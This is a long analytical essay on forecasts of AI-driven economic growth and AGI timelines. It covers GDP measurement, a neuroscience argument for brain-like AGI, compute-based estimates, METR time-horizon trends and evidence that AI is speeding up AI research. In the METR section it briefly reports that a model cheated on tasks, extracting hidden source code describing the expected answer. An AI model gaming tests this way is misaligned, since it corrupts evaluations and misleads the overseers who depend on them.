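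AI revenue can grow without adding to output. If employers spend $12 trillion on AI and cut $12 trillion from wages, GDP doesn't rise unless the AI produces more than the workers did or the workers find other work. Some of today's revenue also comes from start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, and that revenue would fall if the investors stopped funding them.

Still, the industry's small size today is not evidence against fast growth later, because it would be the same whether growth was about to stop or continue. The $105 billion is less than 0.1% of world GDP, but four more years of growth at OpenAI's 2025 rate would raise it to more than 10%.

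The revenue is also consistent with the weak productivity figures. If American customers pay $60 billion a year for AI, or 0.2% of US GDP, and get $3 of benefit for every dollar, the benefit is 0.6% of GDP. If that benefit built up over three years, it added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is less than the ordinary revisions to a quarterly estimate.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. Trammell explains that real GDP weights each good by what people spend on it, so a free good adds nothing to GDP, however useful it is.

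Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to value free and cheap AI directly in a 2025 article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for the 82 million adults who used it. This is around 0.3% of GDP and many times what users paid in 2024. People are not very good at answering such questions, so the total is only a rough guide.

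New goods are also a problem for this method. To calculate growth, statisticians need a quantity from the year before, and a new good has none. They can record later increases in its sales, but they mostly miss the benefit of having it for the first time. A cure for a disease could therefore add less to GDP than the years of treatment it replaces.

As a good's price falls, each extra unit of it adds less to GDP. If a service makes up 0.1% of spending, and a 90% fall in its price leads people to buy ten times as much, its share of spending stays the same and GDP rises by only about 0.2%. AI could do vastly more work in this way while hardly changing the growth rate.

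A cheaper substitute can make output appear to fall. Suppose the people of a town buy 1,000 wills a year from lawyers at $1,000 each, then all switch to an AI system that produces equally good ones for $10. If statisticians treat the two as the same product, they record a 99% fall in price and no change in output. If they treat the AI system as a new product, they record $1 million less in legal services and $10,000 more in software. GDP recovers when the residents spend the money they saved and the lawyers find other work.

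These omissions make GDP a poor measure of how much AI improves people's lives, but they offer only limited support for the high forecasts. GDP also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics, search engines and free video calls, so the 2% record already leaves out a great deal. AI's unmeasured benefits would have to be much larger than those of earlier inventions to break from that record. The explosive growth that Byrnes and Erdil and Besiroglu describe would also be easy to notice, because an economy that doubled every two or three years by building machines would need to add power stations, factories and robots at a similar pace, and these can be counted directly.

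## The neuroscience case for brain-like AI within ten to twenty years

The experiments and statistics so far cover language models and the tools built on them. Byrnes expects explosive growth from a different kind of AI, which nobody has built, so weak productivity figures are hardly evidence against his view. He argues from neuroscience that this AI could arrive fairly soon.

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take less than five or more than 25. He gives this estimate in *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026. In the same post, he calls its arrival in the next decade or two plausible, and guesses that it is likely.

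He divides the work into understanding how the brain learns, giving an AI the innate drives that direct its learning, and turning the design into a working system.

### The learning algorithm

Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that most of the brain's complexity comes from learning, so engineers would not have to design it. This is his reply to the many people who expect brain-like AGI to take centuries because the brain is so complicated. He thinks learning accounts for most of the complexity in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head, which together make up more than 90% of the brain by volume. In his view, these regions start out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only as it learns. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth.

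Genes still supply the newborn brain's rules for learning, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so it isn't a blank slate. Deep learning is similar. An engineer writes a fairly short program that starts with random numbers, and training adjusts them until the system is useful. The engineer can train another system without understanding what the first one learned. Byrnes therefore argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain.

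He has several kinds of evidence, of uneven strength.

**Uniformity.** The cortex handles vision, language, movement and planning, yet Byrnes believes that every part of it runs roughly the same algorithm. Regions differ in their connections and cell shapes, and most have between three and six layers. But three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex. This is easier to explain if both run versions of one algorithm, because two unrelated algorithms usually have no useful intermediate. If one algorithm does all these jobs, it must learn them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, can likewise learn to produce text, images or robot movements, depending on its training data.

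If the cortex is uniform, this is a good argument for learning, but researchers disagree about whether it is. A 2016 study distinguished 180 areas of the human cortex. Byrnes replies that engineers could copy such details from published research, and that an AGI might not need them all.

In the cerebellum and several other parts of the brain, vast numbers of granule cells mix incoming signals in different combinations. Byrnes thinks each cell receives a random selection of nearby signals. If so, genes cannot specify in advance what each mixture will be good for, and the next layer of cells has to learn it. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the equivalent wiring, though Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates.

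The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells. Recording one yes-or-no choice for each cell would take more than six gigabytes, so the genome can't contain a list of their connections. But it could contain short rules that produce useful wiring, just as a short computer program can draw an elaborate picture. The genome's small size therefore doesn't show that the cortex starts out useless.

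Some infants recover fully from brain damage, and people can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum. These cases suggest that an AGI could do without some of the brain's structure. They are weaker evidence that the rest is simple, because these people still rely on everything else they inherited through evolution.

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does must come from the brainstem or hypothalamus, or from learning in the womb. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But evidence from babies' behaviour is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts of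 music. Older babies may have learned what they do, since by three months they have been awake for about four million seconds. To refute Byrnes, an experiment would have to show both that a behaviour was unlearned and that the cortex produced it.

Byrnes says he is confident in the theory mainly because he has assumed it for years and found that it kept explaining facts about the brain and behaviour. That is a sensible reason for him to believe it, but a weaker one for anyone else, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

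Byrnes also argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple because people invented quantum mechanics, which has no counterpart in the world their brains evolved in. An algorithm that relied on very general regularities, such as patterns recurring and things being made of other things, might eventually work out quantum mechanics. He can't see how an intricate collection of special-purpose mechanisms would.

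### How much evolution supplies

Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who explain much of the mind through evolution, hold that people are born with specialised mental abilities. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*, that animals owe much of their behaviour to wiring they are born with. If the cortex contains a lot of this wiring, engineers might have to reproduce far more than a learning algorithm.

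Byrnes objects that Zador's paper treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem. This is a good reply to many examples of instinct. A mouse innately runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which looks like an approaching bird, but the circuit that detects the shape is in the brainstem, so the behaviour isn't evidence about whether the cortex learns from scratch.

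The reply works less well against researchers who accept that the cortex learns but think evolution gave it a head start. They compare a newborn's cortex to an AI model that has had general training and now has to adapt to particular tasks. Byrnes rejects this because he doesn't think genes could place useful knowledge in the right cells.

Even if the cortex does have a head start, brain-like AGI need not be centuries away. Language models begin with random numbers and learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so extra training can sometimes make up for missing innate structure. But that training would require more data and computing power, which would weaken Byrnes's view that brain-like AGI will be cheap to train. Pinker's and Zador's arguments are therefore more serious objections to the early part of his range than to the later part.

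### The innate drives

According to Byrnes, a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a person's learns to win other people's respect mainly because the brainstem and hypothalamus reward different behaviour in each species. An AGI would also need rewards, to direct an algorithm that can learn almost anything.

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that general intelligence needs only a few drives. One is curiosity, which helped AI systems learn difficult video games. Curiosity alone might leave an AGI absorbed in the shapes of clouds, so it would probably also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. The brainstem seems to direct babies' attention to faces and speech. Byrnes points out that software can already recognise human speech, so engineers could easily reward an AI for listening to it.

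An AGI might need these drives only at the start. Once it knew enough to work on a better solar cell, it would look for new information because that helped with the task.

Byrnes leaves out love, guilt, fear of spiders and most other human drives because people who lack some of them can still be intelligent. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala (a part of the brain involved in fear) and feels hardly any negative social emotions. But each of these people grew up with many other drives intact, so the cases show that a person can do without particular drives, not that a mind could develop normally without nearly all of them.

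The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone accepts Byrnes's division of the brain but expects the surprises in a different part. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, while the signals that guide what a system learns remain "deeply underexplored". A 2023 study of mice found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types. Marblestone concludes that much of the brain's specialised design evolved there.

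This evidence supports the first part of Byrnes's argument, because it suggests that the brain regions that learn are simpler than the regions that direct them. It could also make the second part harder to defend. Marblestone describes Byrnes's proposal that hundreds or thousands of circuits link learned concepts to innate reactions, so that a mistake in front of a colleague can produce shame. If most of these circuits serve hunger, fear and friendship, an AGI could be capable without them, but engineers would have much more to work out if many also help people learn to reason.

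Byrnes considers only what an AGI would need in order to be capable. An AGI that cared about people would need other drives, which nobody knows how to build. He expects developers to go ahead without them, so his forecast includes no delay for safety.

### Scaling and debugging

Once researchers have an algorithm, engineers still have to write fast software for it, fix its faults and train it. Byrnes expects this to add only a couple of years. He gave some of his reasons in a 2024 reply to Dileep George, an AI researcher trying to work out the cortex's algorithm: the AI industry already has the chips, software and engineers to train very large systems, and could quickly redirect them to a better algorithm.

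A child takes about twenty years to become a competent adult, but Byrnes guesses that an AGI would need only months. It could read and watch videos ten or a hundred times faster than a person. Ten copies could also hold ten conversations at once and then combine what they had learned, although the combining is uncertain because it depends on an algorithm that nobody has seen.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By Byrnes's account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models. His low estimate follows mostly from his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, so it isn't separate evidence for that belief.

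### Which part determines the date

| Part of the work | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Understand the learning algorithm | Possibly within 5 years, possibly 100 |
| Build the necessary drives | Possibly a couple of attempts, possibly very hard |
| Scale up, debug and train | Probably a couple of years |

Nearly all the uncertainty about timing is in the first two rows. Some researchers could work on the drives while others looked for the learning algorithm, so the algorithm probably matters most. Byrnes declines to predict when somebody will find it. He says he doesn't know whether scientists will understand the cortex, striatum and cerebellum well enough in 20 years.

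His argument is therefore a strong reply to people who are sure that AGI is centuries away. They assume that engineers would have to reproduce the whole brain, and he gives good reasons to think that much less would be enough. But he has no measure of how much researchers still have to discover or how fast they are discovering it. His range of 5 to 25 years is a personal judgement, and someone who accepted all of the neuroscience could reasonably estimate 50 years.

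A simple algorithm may also be hard to find. Byrnes himself makes this point in *Foom & Doom 1*, in answer to the objection that somebody would already have discovered such a valuable idea. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a $1 million prize that might have an elegant proof. Mathematicians have been looking for that proof since 1859. The comparison explains why the brain's algorithm could still be unknown, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will find it by 2051.

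Neuroscience has made slow progress on this question. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers. Byrnes says that decades of work and billions of dollars have produced dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and only toy simulations based on them. Marblestone calls knowledge of the brain "primitive". He estimates that refining and testing Byrnes's ideas about how innate drives connect to learned concepts would require huge brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. He gives no date for AGI, though he suggests that AI researchers may learn from the brain's reward signals in "the 2030s and beyond".

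Byrnes can reply that detailed maps are unnecessary for building AGI. Researchers might also reinvent the algorithm without studying the brain. Neuroscience had little influence on the transformer, although it inspired parts of earlier AI systems, including the replay of past experience. If the next breakthrough comes from AI research, the slow pace of neuroscience is a poor guide to when it will arrive. The pace of AI research may be a better guide, but Byrnes doesn't use it to calculate his range.

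### Whether language models are enough

Brain-like AGI may come too late to matter much for the growth forecasts if language models become AGI first. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He believes language models will never get there, whatever extra training and software they are given. In *Foom & Doom 1* he declines to argue for this belief, admits that he could be wrong and expects to find out quite soon. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

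In the announcement of his revised series, Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, which he thinks prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know. Human societies developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy from nothing, and he doubts that billions of today's language models could do the same even in thousands of years.

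Marblestone also notes that people learn continuously, while a language model's knowledge is fixed after training. Many AI researchers think a large enough model would know enough to manage without continuous learning. Marblestone says that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

Progress in 2026 has made the argument from imitation less convincing. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model can solve such a problem in a way nobody has shown it. Even Acemoglu has praised the models' advances in mathematical proof. Agents succeed at freelance projects much more often than they did a year ago, partly because they have larger budgets.

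Other results fit Byrnes's view better. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but chose poor experiments. A company's founder has to make similar choices for years. None of these tests lasts that long, so they can't show whether later language models will pass Byrnes's test. But they do show that several obstacles have become smaller in a short time, which makes the claim that language models will never pass it look overconfident.

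Economists usually expect each industry to spend years adapting AI to its own work. Byrnes instead expects an AGI to learn the work by itself, much as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. That would remove one cause of slow diffusion, though not the others.

### If AI needs another breakthrough

Some critics of language models agree with Byrnes that AGI requires a new approach, or "paradigm", but conclude that AGI must be far away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AGI might use deep learning but not language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI requires a new paradigm and asks how long the next breakthrough would take.

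He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. It is now nine years since the transformer, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figure is 16 years. The general formula is

chance of a breakthrough within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last one)

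Alexander applies the rule to the first two breakthroughs in this table. The third, multi-layer neural networks, is also on his list of landmarks, and the same rule gives a much longer wait for another advance of that size.

| Most recent advance of the size required | Years ago | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 53% | 74% |
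| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 38% | 61% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 8% | 14% | 30% |

The rule gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years for the first row and within about five years for the second. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to become AGI have similar timelines. He considers his figures cautious because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help them.

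His estimate is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that a new paradigm must be decades away. But it depends heavily on which row is right, and nobody knows how different AGI will be from today's systems. It also gives the chance of an advance of a certain size, which might still fall short of AGI. If AGI required two such advances in sequence, it would take longer.

Alexander and Byrnes disagree more about what would happen next. Alexander argues that AI companies have little reason to replace language models while making them larger keeps improving them. If the improvement stopped, he argues, companies would spend a few months trying ideas already proposed, and progress would then continue at about the same rate. He therefore thinks the trend in language models is the best guide to future AI, even if something else eventually replaces them. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer,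 but he attributes most of that delay to building bigger systems, which companies have now done.

Byrnes expects a much sharper break. He thinks the new AI will need so little computing power that a small group could develop it while almost everybody else is focused on language models. He also doubts that language models will find the new algorithm themselves, and expects them to help researchers about as much as earlier software tools did. If they help much more than that, the new AI is more likely to arrive early in his range.

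History gives more support to Alexander. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and Bitcoin, but far fewer people were looking for those than are now looking for better AI. A sudden leap remains possible because the brain already uses a very different learning algorithm. Trends in language models, adoption and GDP would give little warning of such a leap.

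## Timelines from computing power and measured progress

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is a judgement about how soon somebody will discover an algorithm. Other forecasters try to calculate a date. Some estimate how much computing power AGI would need and work out when companies will have it. Others measure what AI can do now and extend the trend.

### How much computing the brain does

The first method starts from the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) a computer would need each second to do the brain's work. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, investigated this for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to one that counts the signals passing between brain cells:

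FLOP per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between brain cells) by an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second through each, and by the 1 to 100 FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of a signal. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He checked this range against software that imitates part of the visual system and against the physical limit on how much computing the brain could do with the energy it uses.

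Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers, and they assume the computer has enough memory and the right software. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could already do 10^14 FLOP per second and a $1 billion supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17, but Carlsmith warned that his estimate did not imply AGI would arrive soon.

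Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 FLOP per second is a generous upper limit. He thinks Carlsmith's lower values for synapses and signals are closer to the truth, and that one FLOP per signal is enough. Engineers who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to imitate its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from 2023 could run human-level AGI at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

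Byrnes's argument about memory is less secure. He first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which the computer's graphics card could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That is more than the card can hold, and the card could read through it only ten times a second, but Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the brain's efficiency, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 such cards because of memory, which would still be a small purchase for an AI company.

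### A lifetime of learning

An AGI must be trained before it can be run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP in the time a person takes to grow up and master a profession. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. These are 20 times and 500 times the brain's thirty-year total.

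| Brain's speed, FLOP per second | Where the figure comes from | 30 years of learning, FLOP | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper limit | 10^23 | 5,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | Level that Carlsmith thinks is probably far more than enough | 10^30 | 1/2,000 as much |

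Unless the brain's speed is far above Carlsmith's main range, a leading company already has enough computing power to train an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. The date such an AI arrives therefore depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, and no longer on hardware.

Current AI doesn't learn as efficiently as a human brain. Byrnes points out that by the time a competent engineer is 20, their brain has done only about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that for AI the ratio of training computation to a year's work might be several hundred million. If it were 300 million, and a year of AI work took as much computation as a year of human thought, training would require about 10^31 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as Grok 4. The lifetime comparison is therefore good evidence that computing power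 would not delay brain-like AGI, but it is little help in estimating how much more computing language models would need.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, turned estimates like these into a forecast in 2020. Her report became known as "biological anchors" because it used facts about living things to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One group of anchors started from the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. Another anchor was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then estimated when companies would be able to afford the training:

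effective computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Her median date was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks the method worked well but one inaccurate estimate made the result wrong. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would become more efficient. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for an AI that nobody has built. Epoch AI later put the rate for leading models at about 200% a year.

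Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task as simple as AlexNet's, while leading models still had plenty of room to improve. This error and some smaller ones in the same direction led Cotra to expect effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the gap to be crossed at about a trillionfold. If growth is constant from 2020, closing that gap takes until 2042 at Cotra's rate and until 2032 at the actual rate. The published models are more complicated and give different dates, but they are just as sensitive to the growth rate. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

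The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander says the forecast hardly changes if every anchor is removed except the one based on a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days. Critics had concentrated on the strange anchors, but Cotra had written that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

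Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected calculations based on existing methods to become irrelevant once a new kind of AI appeared. He added that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander thinks this last argument was sound, because it gave two ways for AGI to arrive earlier than Cotra expected. But he notes that no new kind of AI has yet replaced deep learning, and that progress has remained about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed.

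Cotra's growth rate was clearly wrong, but nobody can yet tell whether her date was, because AGI doesn't exist. When Alexander calls her forecast twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect, but that is weaker support than a match with what actually happens.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a much lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

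| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not stop it | 70% |
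| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not stop it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, so both skeptics knew the technology. They also set a high bar for AGI. It had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour, and companies had to be using it on a large scale.

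The lowest probability in the table comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and depends on their estimate of the brain's computing power. They put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. If his figure is right, an AGI would be much cheaper to run and the world would need far fewer chips. Raising their probabilities for running cost and chip supply to 90% each, and leaving the other eight alone, increases the overall probability from 0.4% to 4.4%.

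The usual objection to this kind of calculation is that it gives a low answer for almost any subject. Ten conditions with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all coming true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that they did not require any particular technology and that they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster in a world that already has AGI.

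Their reply is only partly convincing. AGI may not need to learn faster than people, since a company could train one AGI slowly and copy it. The last five rows together give just a 38% chance that nothing derails AGI, but a war or depression would have to come early enough and last long enough to delay AGI beyond 2043. Small underestimates in several rows also compound when multiplied. The 0.4% is probably much too low. The list is still useful because several of its conditions, especially robots and chip production, are also necessary for explosive growth and don't follow from a clever algorithm.

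### Extending time horizons

The rival method uses measured progress instead of an estimate of the brain's computing power. METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and records how long the people took. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

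METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised its method and added more tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Other interpretations of the data give about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

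METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave it a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table extends that figure to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

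All three rows assume a constant doubling time, but *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budget, but once it becomes a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

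The starting point is also uncertain. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If a model passes nearly all of them, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes, counted them as failures or left them out.

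METR published a new set of tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old tests, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the longest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

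### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, use time horizons to forecast when AI will take over AI research. One of their milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that its company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

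| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explains why the first date had moved. METR's revised trend was faster, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also shortened the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

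The forecasters describe this dependence on judgement as a huge weakness. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also noted strong disagreement about whether the doubling time will keep getting shorter. They therefore added one method based on how much AI speeds up engineers and another based on AI companies' revenue.

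In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. Their scenario was still much closer than a forecast of little change would have been.

The move to 2027 in November followed a single report about Anthropic.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

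In September METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, partly to judge whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. In a more thorough investigation that was already under way, four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

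METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

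Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8) as fast. *AI 2027* had placed that much acceleration five months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had not expected this, and all of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

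Outsiders can't check the most important part of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published report. The company said the information could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR warned that its measure could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

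OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster. The two AI developers may really be progressing at different speeds, or the difference may come from how each built its index and which unreleased models it included.

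Even a true doubling would not prove that progress will keep accelerating. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times. Forecasters who move their dates by a year or more after one heavily redacted report could move them back just as quickly.

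### From software tasks to other work

OpenAI has also published how often its agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own.

| Length of task for a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in the latest figures |
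|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents fail slightly more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. They would complete most eight-hour tasks if a 50% horizon measured on tests applied directly to this work. The comparison is rough because METR's figure of at least 16 hours is for a different company's model, but the gap is large.

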